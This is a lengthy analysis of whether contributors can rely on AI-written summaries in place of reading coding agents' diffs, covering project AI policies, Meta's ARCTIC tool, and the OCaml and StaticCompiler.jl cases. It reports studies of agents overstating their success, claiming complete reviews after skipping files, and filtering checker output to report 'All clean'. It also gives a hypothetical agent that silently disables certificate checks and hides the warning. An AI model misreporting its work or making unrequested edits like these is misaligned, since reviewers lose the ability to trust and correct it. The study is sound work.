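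Node.js' *ai guidelines*, an early draft of the project's proposed rules, instructed contributors to "Own every line you submit" and made them responsible for all the code in the pull request. People can accept responsibility for things they haven't read, so this instruction alone doesn't rule out relying on a walkthrough. The draft's requirement to check a model's descriptions of Node.js against the source is more relevant. It concerned existing code, but it would be strange not to apply the same check to a model's description of new code.

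The *AI contribution policy* of Autoware, an open source project for self-driving vehicles, comes closest to addressing this question directly. It requires contributors to read every line before submitting. It also recommends AI reviews by an agent that did not write the code, but only as a supplement to the contributor's own review. Contributors may post an AI-generated summary during a discussion only if they mark it as such and add a conclusion in their own words. The policy also says that if a colleague could not review the change line by line without AI help, the contributor should have the agent write something simpler.

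Under Meta's workflow, the opposite is true for changes that qualify. The attestation is oddly worded for this purpose, because the author attests that the change is correct, which is a stronger claim than having read it and harder to support from a summary.

### The case for replacing the diff

A contributor can safely read a summary in place of the diff if four things are true:

1. The summary is accurate.
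2. It omits nothing that matters.
3. Its errors are independent of the errors in the code.
4. The reader would notice a gap.

Accuracy is the easiest to defend, since models are often good at describing code. At Meta, engineers gave a thumbs-up to 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated. But ARCTIC generates those summaries without using the code, so that it can later compare the intent with what the agent did. An accurate intent summary therefore describes what the author asked for, which they presumably already knew.

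A summary has to leave things out, so the tool must choose the right things to keep. ARCTIC's ranked list is a serious attempt at this. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found real problems, counting only problems that were visible from the diff. The list matched 9.7% of them, compared with 3.3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. An author who relied on the list would have missed about nine in ten of these problems. The list may be more useful than that figure suggests, because the test didn't count real problems that the reviewers overlooked, but it still leaves out much that matters.

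A summary's independence from the agent that wrote the code can matter more than its overall accuracy. Suppose 5 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault. If summaries omit one fault in ten, about the rate at which they omit other important details, a reader who relies on them will miss one fault in every 200 changes. If they repeat the agent's misunderstandings and omit eight faults in ten, the reader will miss eight in every 200. The reader could find both kinds of summary equally accurate on everything else.

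Some tools make this kind of shared error more likely. Bernstein builds its summary partly from the agent's own progress reports. Plannotator, a project that makes a tool for reviewing agents' work, points out that GitHub's Copilot can use an agent's session logs to explain the agent's pull request. If the logs wrongly describe a change as only tidying the error handling, the summary may well repeat the mistake.

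Meta's designers anticipated this. To calculate drift, one process infers the intent without seeing the code, another describes the code without seeing the conversation or the change's written summary, and a model compares the results. This removes one way the agent's misunderstanding could reach the reader. But similar models may still overlook the same line, and the drift score can't reflect a line that the description of the code leaves out.

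The reader is also unlikely to notice a gap, because a summary with something missing reads as smoothly as a complete one. Asking questions helps a little. CodeRabbit has a chat agent that answers them, and Kamalı and colleagues propose one that lets reviewers question each part of the analysis behind a structured summary. A reader who already suspects a problem can use these tools to confirm it, but few people would think to ask whether a change that adds retries has also altered the security settings.

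Supporters of replacement would do better to argue that people skim large diffs anyway than to defend all four premises. A summary would then only have to work better than a tired reviewer's skim of a thousand lines. Good evidence shows that people skim, including the Salesforce figures on review time. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Some people may have read those changes without commenting, but it is hard to believe that most were read closely.

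Supporters can also point to Meta's early results. During the rollout in spring 2026, nobody attributed a defect to a change that had gone through ARCTIC's self-review. However, 0.33% of those changes were reverted, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early version. The rate is less reassuring because the easiest route to a merge was for changes that ARCTIC had judged low-risk, so one would expect fewer reverts than usual. The comparison is weak evidence for either side, because teams opted in and the paper doesn't say how many changes were self-reviewed. A rate of 0.33% is about one revert per 300 changes, so a handful of reverts could account for the whole difference.

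The skimming argument is strongest for a second reviewer at a company, who has to deal with whatever size of change arrives. It is much weaker for an open source contributor, who decided how much the agent would write and can submit less of it. A person with twenty minutes can also use both methods, spending two minutes on the summary and eighteen on the parts of the diff that look riskiest, which is surely better than spending all twenty on the summary or on skimming the whole diff. So the argument supports using summaries to direct a limited reading of the diff, but not skipping the diff altogether.

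Supporters also argue that understanding the intent of a change matters more than reading every line. *Pull Requests Were Never Really About the Code* (2026) argues that good reviewers catch bugs because they understand what a change is for, and that tests should do most of the checking for correctness. Its author, who has led several engineering teams, gives the example of an overhaul of an internal machine learning framework that touched more than a hundred files. The reviewer saw no hope of understanding it from the diff, so the colleague who had made the change explained each major decision aloud, and the conversation served as the review.

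That worked because the colleague had a precise mental model of the system. If a contributor knows an agent's change only from its summary, the contributor and reviewer would just be discussing the summary. The reviewer might usefully discover this by asking a few pointed questions, but would learn little about the code.

Agents also make changes that nobody requested. Maddila and colleagues treat these as one of the two main types of drift, ranging from a useful extra check to edits that delete functionality. Discussing intent can help a reviewer establish that a feature is a good idea and has a sound design, but it is a poor way to find a line that nobody intended to write.

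### A 600-line change to an upload client

Suppose a contributor asks an agent to make a file-upload client try again when the network drops. The agent changes 600 lines: 130 in a new file called `retry.py`, 110 in `upload.py`, 90 in `errors.py`, 20 in `session.py` and 250 in the tests. Its summary is "Adds retries and tidies error handling." The diff of `session.py` includes this hunk, the name for a block of neighbouring changes:

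```diff
 def make_session(config):
     session = requests.Session()
-    session.verify = config.ca_bundle
+    session.verify = False
     session.headers["Authorization"] = config.token
     return session
```

The deleted line made the client check the server's certificate to confirm that it had reached the real server. Without the check, someone who controls the network between them can pose as the server and collect the files and the login token. An agent might delete the line because its new tests used a local server with a self-made certificate. Once the check is off, the tests pass and uploads work normally. The Requests library would print a warning about the unverified connection, but suppose the agent silenced it in `errors.py`. The agent could describe that change as tidying, and everything in the summary would still be true.

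A contributor who reads the summary instead of the code will approve the change. Pseudocode might not help, because "open a session, send each piece, wait and try again if it fails" is a fair outline of the code with or without the certificate check. A tool like ARCTIC could do better, because disabling this check is a well-known mistake and a list that prioritizes security should put it near the top. Even a simple rule-based scanner can find it.

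Subtler faults are harder for any of these tools to catch. If the server stores a file but its reply gets lost, the new code might send the file again and create a duplicate. The summary "Adds retries" would describe that code accurately without revealing the fault.

A layered reading order would probably show the contributor `session.py` early, because the upload code depends on it. That helps, since people find more bugs in the first file they read. The altered line is on the screen, but the contributor still has to notice it, and a caption such as "sets up the connection" could encourage them to move on too quickly.

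A contributor who reads the summary first and then the whole diff has the same opportunity to see the line and more reason to question it, because neither retries nor error handling requires a change to certificate checking. But the summary could also lead them to expect only routine edits. At 300 lines an hour, reading all 600 lines takes two hours, which would just fit into one of the Department of Energy's walkthrough sessions.

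### How to describe a partial review

Contributors who have read only part of a change can describe their review truthfully by specifying which part. In a sample disclosure from PKP, which makes open source software for scholarly publishing, a contributor admits that "my SQL skills are rusty" and reports having reviewed the code and tested it locally. The admission usefully warns maintainers that the contributor may have missed something, but "reviewed" is as vague here as it is beside a tick box. Autoware's sample statement is more precise: the contributor "read the full diff twice".

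For the upload client, a truthful statement of partial review might be:

> I read `retry.py` and `upload.py` in full, 240 of the 600 changed lines. For `session.py`, `errors.py` and the tests, I read only the agent's summary and have not checked it against the code. The tests pass. I have not tried uploading to a real server.

However, an honest statement doesn't make a partial review sufficient. LLVM and Autoware both require contributors to read everything before asking for review, so at either project this contributor should first spend another hour and a quarter on the remaining 360 lines. At a project that accepts partial reviews, the maintainer can see from the statement that they need to open `session.py`, where the disabled check is one of only 20 changed lines.

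## How accurate AI-written summaries are and how they affect reviewers

An AI-written summary can make a false statement, such as claiming that the change adds a test when it doesn't, or leave something out, such as a disabled certificate check in the upload client. Researchers have mostly measured false statements because anyone can check them against the diff, while a reader looking for omissions has no specific claim to check.

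### Pull request descriptions compared with the code

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). A curated subset covers 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, took 23,247 closed pull requests from that subset and scored how well each title and description matched the code. The score runs from 0 to 1:

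score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

"Scope" measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. "File types" measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. "Task type" measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". The researchers treated a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, a threshold they chose using 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand.

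Only 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below the threshold, but the score is crude. On the hand-labelled sample, it detected 55% of the serious mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false positives. Correcting for both errors gives a rate of about 2.4%. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers spread their labelled sample across the range of scores, while nearly all the pull requests in the full set scored high. Mismatches that the score misses are therefore probably more common in the full set than in the sample.

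More seriously, the score doesn't measure whether individual sentences are true. A description of the upload change would score well if it mentioned retries, error handling and tests at a suitable length, even if it never mentioned certificates.

Gong and colleagues classified 432 fully or partly mismatched descriptions by hand. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the code didn't contain, which they call phantom changes. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Copilot produced most of the phantom changes. Cursor, Devin and Codex most often understated the scope, so omissions may be the more typical problem outside Copilot.

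Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions seriously mismatched the code, and 80.0% of the others. Among those that merged, the mismatched ones took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Gong and colleagues found that the association held after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. They suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust.

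I think unfinished work explains much of the gap in merge rates, rather than reviewers rejecting inaccurate descriptions. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only 8 of those. The researchers recommend checking for warning signs such as an empty diff and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", so in many of these pull requests the agent probably posted a plan and never delivered the code. The mismatched pull requests also drew fewer reviews and comments than the others, which would be odd if reviewers were reading them closely and rejecting them for inaccuracy. Without Copilot, the gap is smaller, with projects merging about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 83% of the others.

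Merge rates in AIDev are a poor guide to how human readers respond. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) found in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* that more than half of the merged pull requests they studied were merged within five minutes, largely through automation. They also warn that the dataset, which ends in August 2025, is becoming outdated. Codex wrote about two-thirds of the pull requests in their sample.

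Agents' descriptions of their code changes don't look much worse than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared samples of 647 agent and 571 human pull requests and used a model to score how close two texts are in meaning. Agents scored higher on messages for single commits (a median of 0.72 against 0.68) and slightly lower on descriptions of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which also used the AIDev dataset, found agents' descriptions slightly more consistent with the code than people's.

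But a similar description can still be inaccurate, since "uploads files with certificate checking" and "uploads files without certificate checking" are very similar sentences. Pham and Ghaleb also compared each pull request's description with its commit messages. If an agent wrote both and made the same mistake in each, the mistake would raise the score.

### Agents' reports of their own work

Agents' reports look much less accurate when their claims are checked one at a time. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from logs of real developers' sessions with coding agents. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the log of the agent's actions, and another verified the result. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported. The paper's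 detection figures imply that about a fifth of the individual claims had one of these faults.

The researchers also examined 339 claims from cases where the agent backed down after a user challenged it. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings". The agent did make the edit, but the user interface always requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect. A reviewer could read every line of that diff and still believe the claim, because the unchanged interface code wasn't in the diff.

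Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." The line showed that the check had run but didn't rule out errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

The agents made these reports to users during sessions, not in pull request descriptions. Some of the errors, such as claiming that a fix was live on a server, would rarely matter in a pull request. Others would also appear in the description, since an agent that drafts it at the end of a session works from the same account of what it did. The developers also chose to publish their logs, so they may not be typical. The 37% figure is a reason to distrust agents' descriptions, but it isn't an estimate of how many are wrong.

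Agents seem to do better on small, well-defined tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and tool in small repositories, each with a tempting shortcut that made the task look finished. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported success after taking the shortcut. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex had run the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where this could be checked. An agent's statement that it ran the tests may therefore be fairly reliable, but its conclusions from them deserve more suspicion, since several of the false reports in Yang and colleagues' study came with tests that had passed.

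Software can catch many of these false claims. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to build a detector that compares a report with the session log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%. Contributors could run a check like this before submitting, but maintainers usually couldn't because they don't have the log. Because the detector examines claims, it can do little to catch an edit that the report never mentions.

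### What agents leave out

To count omissions, researchers need to know what a complete account would have contained. To establish this, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review a set of files, then checked the logs to see which ones the agents had opened. They ran twelve models on up to five tasks, including a security audit and a decision on whether software was ready to release. The researchers had planted defects in the files, all of which fitted within each model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

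A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient criterion, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
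| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted to skipping files missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Readers of reviews from the last two groups had no such warning. Models also differed in how they misled readers. When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, it falsely claimed to have read everything 59% of the time and admitted the omission the rest of the time. Grok-4.6 rarely made false claims, but it did not mention the skipped files in 66% of its incomplete reviews.

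If a tool skips a file, its walkthrough of the change will probably leave out whatever was wrong there. In the experiment, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

I wouldn't apply these rates to an ordinary pull request. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. None of the tasks involved summarising a diff, and a model is much less likely to skip part of a 600-line change, though a 19,000-line change is closer to what they tested.

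Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, the logs contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, but none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. One of the nine also left out four drops in performance that the agent itself had recorded.

OpenAI found a related problem in November 2026. According to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

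The tests measured whether a model tells the user about an obstacle. This matters for a pull request if, for example, an agent can't find a test's sample data, invents some, and then describes the test as passing. The contributor would want to know about the missing data whether or not the agent meant to hide it. But the tests don't compare summaries with diffs, so they can't show how often a model fails to mention an unrequested edit. "More often" is also relative to the earlier model, so the rate could still be low.

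Contributors could easily copy OpenAI's remedy by instructing their agent to end each session with a list of anything that blocked it, anything it substituted, and every edit outside the original request. The list may have gaps too, so it can't replace looking at the diff.

### Experiments on reviewers with AI help

Even an accurate summary could make a review worse if it led the reviewer to stop looking for problems. The best-known evidence is Tufano and colleagues' *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 experienced developers reviewed programs with or without an LLM-written review as a starting point. Developers who were given the LLM's review agreed with most of the issues it raised, but they concentrated on the places it had flagged instead of searching elsewhere, and they didn't save any time. Kamalı and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that reviewers with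 AI help find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity defects.

This result is discouraging because the developers' attention narrowed even though the advice was mostly sound. But the study was small, and its LLM was much weaker than today's. A better model might flag the serious defects, and then it would make sense to concentrate on the flagged places. The developers also received a list of problems, which people are likely to go through item by item. A neutral summary might narrow their attention less.

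Showing reviewers AI-written patches can also slow them down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta of a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a patch to address it. In the first trial, in late 2024, reviewers who could see these patches took longer over their reviews. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's patch as well as their colleague's code. When Meta collapsed the patches by default, so that reviewers had to click to see them, the slowdown disappeared.

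The reviewers at Meta read the AI's output because it was in front of them, and didn't just approve it. Similarly, the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study focused on the places the LLM had pointed out. In both cases, the AI's output changed what people spent their time on. If a contributor posts a three-page walkthrough with a small fix, the maintainer may have to check the walkthrough as well.

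More recent experiments don't test summaries against diffs either. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared AI review systems that differed in how much they explained, so every participant had some form of AI help. Each participant saw nine pull requests, chosen to be small enough to finish in the session. The files in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study were also short, averaging 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. These sizes are reasonable for an experiment, but people can read that much code without a summary. The case for relying on a summary is strongest for changes that are too large to read comfortably, and those are the hardest to study.

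### A calculation with invented numbers

These invented numbers illustrate how a summary's omissions combine with a reader's mistakes. Suppose a summary mentions 90% of the risky edits in a set of changes, and someone who reads only the summary catches 60% of those. The reader then catches 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all the risky edits. Reading the summary more carefully can raise that figure to 90% at most.

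Suppose the agent that wrote the code also wrote the summary, and so repeats its own misunderstandings. Say it mentions only 20% of the risky edits it failed to recognise, and the reader catches 30% of those mentioned because the agent describes them as routine. The reader then catches 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the risky edits the agent failed to recognise.

Most of the mistakes that survive until review will be ones the agent didn't notice, because agents tend to fix the ones they notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 risky mistakes, notices 70 and fixes 60 of those. Of the 40 that remain, it noticed 10 and missed 30. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary catches 54% of the 10 and 6% of the 30, or about 7 of the 40.

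For comparison, suppose a somewhat tired reviewer who reads the full diff catches 40% of the mistakes. If they read the agent's summary first, they catch the same share of the mistakes it mentions as before, and still catch 40% of the rest. But if the summary narrows their attention, they might catch only 20% of the rest.

| What the reader uses | Mistakes caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's own summary | 7 (18%) |
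| The agent's summary, then the diff, with narrowed attention | 12 (31%) |
| Only the diff | 16 (40%) |
| The agent's summary, then the diff, with attention unaffected | 17 (43%) |
| Only an independent summary that mentions 90% of the mistakes | 22 (54%) |

With these numbers, a good independent summary works better than a tired reviewer's reading of the diff, as supporters of replacing the diff would hope. The agent's own summary does far worse. It barely helps someone who then reads the whole diff, and it makes their review worse if it narrows their attention. Contributors could reduce that risk by looking through the diff before reading the agent's summary, although the summary would then do less to orient them.

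The result for the independent summary depends on whether a second model detects what the first one missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this on a very small scale, using five Python functions per experiment, each with one planted bug. When Claude reviewed code from its own model family, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how apparent the problem was from the code itself. A panel of four models from three families showed the same range.

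Using another company's model may therefore not be enough. If a billing function breaks a rule that exists only in a contract, any model that wasn't given the contract can miss the error. A person who knows the rule could spot it in the diff, but probably not in a summary that says "calculates the monthly charge".

Nobody seems to have measured the most important numbers in this calculation. There appears to be no published trial that gives some reviewers only an AI-written summary and others the full diff, then counts the serious defects each group finds, and no similar trial of AI-generated walkthroughs or reading orders. In October 2026 Rahman and colleagues were still calling for controlled studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A useful trial would need changes of at least several hundred lines and would have to include some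 planted defects that the summary leaves out.

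## What it means to understand code an agent wrote

A contributor can read every line of an agent's diff and still be unable to explain it. Many projects therefore also have an understanding standard, a rule that contributors must be able to explain and defend the code they submit. These standards differ in how much a contributor has to know and in whether an AI may help them explain the code.

### How strict the standards are

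LLVM's policy states that contributors should be "able to answer questions about their work" during review. An earlier draft was stricter and made them responsible for understanding "everything you submit". The adopted wording is easier to apply because a reviewer can check compliance by asking a question. It also allows for a contributor who needs time to work out an answer. Palisadoes' *AI Use Policy* states that authors should understand the core ideas of an implementation from end to end and be able to justify the design during review.

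Developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, debated a stricter rule in May 2026. In *doc: add an AI contribution policy*, the developer willcl-ark proposed that contributors be able to explain their changes in their own words and not paste an AI's answers to reviewers' questions. Another developer, mzumsande, objected that this would invite contributions from well-meaning Bitcoin users who can't program. They would meet the standard if they "read through their LLM output until they think they understand it" and then summarised it in their own words. Mzumsande acknowledged that some of these people might improve and that the project has to find new contributors somewhere. But because reviewers are scarce and the software is critical to security, mzumsande thought the project should decide whether it wanted such contributions.

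The argument persuaded willcl-ark, who added that contributors shouldn't submit LLM-generated code unless they know the programming language, could have written the code themselves, and understand the surrounding code and the effect of the change. One reviewer wanted contributors to understand each line of the change and be able to recreate it without AI. Another opposed the whole idea, arguing that a written policy wouldn't stop the people causing the trouble. The proposal was still open on 22 June.

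Whether someone could have written the code is an odd test of whether they understand it. An expert may be able to write a function without knowing what the agent's version contains. The test also excludes anyone who used an agent to do something beyond their own skill and then studied the result until they understood it.

Ghostty is a terminal emulator, a program for typing commands to a computer. As of March 2026, its *AI Usage Policy* required contributors to be able to explain what their changes do and how they interact with the larger system "without the aid of AI tools". Without that condition, a contributor could meet the requirement to use their own words by paraphrasing a chatbot.

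Maintaining the code is harder still, because it means fixing and changing it long after the merge. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a contributor to the Mojo programming language describes adding a new hashing interface to its standard library. After the community accepted the proposal, the contributor built a prototype and then submitted a series of pull requests from May 2024 to September 2025. By then, the public interface had changed dramatically. A reviewer can't know in advance that a stranger will do all this, so the ability to maintain code works better as a reason to trust established contributors than as a condition for accepting a first patch.

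The contribution rules of gemini-voyager, a browser extension for Google's Gemini chatbot, are an exception because they don't require contributors to fully understand every line. A project can reasonably choose this if its maintainers are willing to work out the code themselves, but most maintainers are trying to avoid that work.

Any of these wordings may change. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files and found that about half had changed at least once since their creation, in some cases to tighten quality controls or make contributors more accountable.

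### Naur's account of understanding

The policies mostly leave "understand" undefined. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, offered a useful definition in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, which exists in their heads, and that the code and documentation are secondary. By "theory" he meant the kind of knowledge that lets a person do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can:

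- explain how the code relates to the part of the world it deals with
- explain why each part of the code is as it is
- respond sensibly when somebody wants the program to do something new

A contributor who can follow the AI-drafted fix for a memory leak in a network driver knows that the new line frees a buffer when device setup fails. A contributor who understands the fix in Naur's sense also knows under what conditions setup fails on a real machine, why the fix frees the buffer there and not in the calling function, and what would have to change if the driver allocated a second buffer.

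Naur's main evidence was a case in which one group had written a compiler and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and advice from the original programmers. Even so, several of its main proposals ignored facilities that were already in the compiler's design and discussed at length in the documentation, and instead added patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The original programmers saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

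This is only one case, and the second group may have been less capable. Naur's claim that nobody can fully recover a program's theory from its documentation alone also goes further than the case supports. People do take over old programs and learn to change them well. But the case shows how someone can have all the relevant text, and read it in good faith, without learning what they need to make a good change.

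Contributors need to know only the part of the program's theory that their change depends on. If they needed all of it, almost nobody could submit a first patch. Someone fixing a leak in one driver has to know how that driver sets up and shuts down its device, but not how most of the kernel works. A 13,000-line change to a compiler depends on much more of the program's theory.

### Reading, understanding and authorship

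Three invented contributors illustrate why having read the code, understanding it and being able to write it are different things:

| Contributor | Has read every line | Can explain why it works | Could have written it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful reader who can't explain a lock | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An expert who skimmed the boilerplate | No | Yes, if the agent followed the design | Yes |
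| A user who cannot program | Perhaps | No | No |

Suppose an agent adds this method to the upload client so that several uploads can run at once and share a connection:

```python
def get_session(self):
    with self.lock:
        if self.session is None:
            self.session = make_session(self.config)
        return self.session
```

The careful reader can say that the method takes a lock, creates a session if there isn't one, and returns it, but can't tell a reviewer what the lock is for. Without it, two uploads starting at the same moment could both find no session and create one each. If the reviewer thinks the locking is slow and asks whether the check could go before the lock, the reader might agree and have the agent take the lock only to create the session. Both uploads could then pass the check before either created a session, and the duplicate sessions would return. The reader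 followed LLVM's rule on reading the code but would still fail its rule on answering questions about it.

The expert has the opposite problem of understanding the design without having read all the code. They designed the retry logic, can justify every decision and know what would break if somebody changed it. But they only skimmed the tests and the setup code, so they don't know that the agent disabled the certificate check in `session.py`. They understand the program they asked for, but they are submitting a slightly different one. Understanding is harder to acquire than a reading of the code, but it can't substitute for one.

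The user who can't program may know more than the maintainers about one part of Naur's theory, because the user has the problem and can tell whether it has gone away. But the project still needs somebody to take responsibility for the code. According to Scala 3's *LLM POLICY*, the project is likely to reject a contribution if the author "cannot explain why the solution works, even if it does". Scala will occasionally lose a good fix this way. In many cases the user could get most of the benefit by reporting the bug with clear steps to reproduce it. A maintainer who wanted the patch could then adopt it and learn how it works.

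Real contributors can fall in between. Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, noticed a missing optimisation in LLVM and wrote it with Claude Code. As Simon Willison recounts, Gaynor's knowledge of LLVM's internals was years out of date, but Gaynor had used the Alive2 tool to check that the optimised code behaved the same as the original. Gaynor therefore had a good understanding of what the change should do and why it was correct, but knew the surrounding compiler less well.

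Calling the contributor the "author" doesn't settle whether they understand the code. Under the policy of DebOps (2026), a project for managing Debian servers, people who use AI tools are "still the author" of what they submit. The policy also treats "claiming authorship of content originally created by an LLM" as a breach of the code of conduct. These rules are compatible only if "author" means the person who answers for the code in the first and the person who composed it in the second. A standard for understanding concerns answering for the code, which the expert can do without having typed any of it.

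### The OCaml pull request

In November 2025, Joel Reymont submitted more than 13,000 lines of AI-written code to the OCaml programming language. The code would have made OCaml's native compiler produce debugging information in DWARF, a standard format that lets a debugger match machine code to the lines and variables in the source.

Reymont had already used AI to add command history to OCaml's debugger. He announced the DWARF work in *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, a thread on the OCaml forum. He called it "a scientific experiment of sorts" to see how far he could push AI, though he also described AI-written code as "my code and my responsibility". One participant asked why he had chosen DWARF 4 instead of DWARF 5. Reymont answered, "Something about the macOS linker crashing and DWARF 5 not being as widespread." Another participant suggested, half seriously, that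 the choice came from the model's training data, because somebody had proposed DWARF 4 support for OCaml in 2016.

People also advised Reymont to talk to the compiler's developers before going further, because the change would affect so many parts of it. One of them said that work on DWARF 5 was under way in OxCaml, a version of OCaml from the trading firm Jane Street, and that they hoped to bring it into OCaml the following year. The developer suggested that Reymont help with that work instead of starting again, and offered to discuss it.

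Reymont described the process in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the code, OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, and Claude addressed the problems Codex found. When Claude kept getting stuck, Codex wrote roughly the last tenth. Reymont wrote none of the code and called his work "directing, shaping, cajoling and reviewing" over several days. By then the change used DWARF 5 and let a programmer set breakpoints in the source and inspect variables, although some kinds of data still displayed incorrectly.

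Reymont claimed to understand the result. He wrote that he "wouldn't have known how to implement this before" but was now "able to follow, understand and reason about implementation", and that anyone with a problem should come to him.

Some of the new files named Mark Shinwell of Jane Street as their author. When OCaml developers asked why, Reymont replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in joshua stein, 2025). On the forum, a developer with a similar change in progress thought Reymont's was largely a copy of OxCaml's work, partly because both lacked the same features. Reymont responded that he had asked an AI to compare the two and "it claims that there are substantial differences". Missing the same features is decent evidence that one piece of work derives from another, and a model's comparison is weak evidence against it.

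Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed the pull request, which no maintainer was willing to take on. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* lists Scherer's reasons: the legal ambiguity of a tool assigning copyright to real people, the lack of prior design discussion, the shortage of reviewers for such a large change, the burden of maintaining it, and the work already under way in OxCaml.

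In his forum post, Reymont quotes a maintainer who thought the two sides had "different-to-the-point-of-being-incompatible" ways of developing software, and that OCaml's lack of a clear AI policy added to the uncertainty. Reymont largely agreed. Projects wanted to discuss and agree on changes before anyone wrote code, while he found it most efficient to give an agent a short goal and review what it did. He decided to build his own compiler instead so he wouldn't have to bother anyone.

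The reasons 21CTO reports don't include a failure to understand the code, though people often cite this case as an example of that. Nearly all of those reasons would still have applied if a compiler expert had written the 13,000 lines by hand. Reymont may well have been able to follow how the code worked. His two weak answers were to questions about why it was the way it was, first about the DWARF version and then about Shinwell's name. Answering such questions takes Naur's kind of understanding, which goes beyond following the code. Reymont would also have failed Bitcoin Core's proposed test, since by his own account he couldn't have written the code himself.

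OCaml now has a written policy, which a maintainer quotes in *Rejecting AI-generated code*, of never accepting "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand" or "experiments involving humans without their advance consent". The maintainer did not want to ban AI altogether. Someone might, for example, use it to draft a unit test, then read, simplify and improve the test until it was good.

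### "Did you read any of this?"

Reymont also sent a large AI-written pull request to StaticCompiler.jl, a package that compiles Julia code into standalone programs. In the thread *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a reviewer asked at the start whether Reymont had "read, understood and reviewed the code". He said he could break the change into smaller parts the following week, and invited people to try the examples in the meantime.

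The reviewer looked at several of the new analyses and found that none did what it claimed, and neither did the tests. One function that was supposed to estimate how many methods a call could lead to always returned 2, with a comment about what "a real implementation" would do. When the reviewer asked, "Did you read any of this?", Reymont answered, "I will have to." The reviewer closed the pull request as slop, describing it as 20,000 lines of unreviewed code with fake tests, and invited him to submit smaller changes that he had read and understood.

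Another participant then tested a feature meant to detect when a program allocates memory. It worked on the example in Reymont's blog post but missed `[1,2,3]`, which creates a small array. The feature looked for particular function names, and Julia translates that expression into a call to a function that wasn't on the list. Adding the name wouldn't have helped much, because the feature also missed other kinds of allocation.

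A moderately careful reader of the code would have noticed that an estimate always returned 2. But every line of the faulty allocation check could look reasonable to someone who didn't know how Julia translates arrays. They would have needed to understand the problem to realise that a list of names was the wrong approach.

### Experiments on coding with AI help

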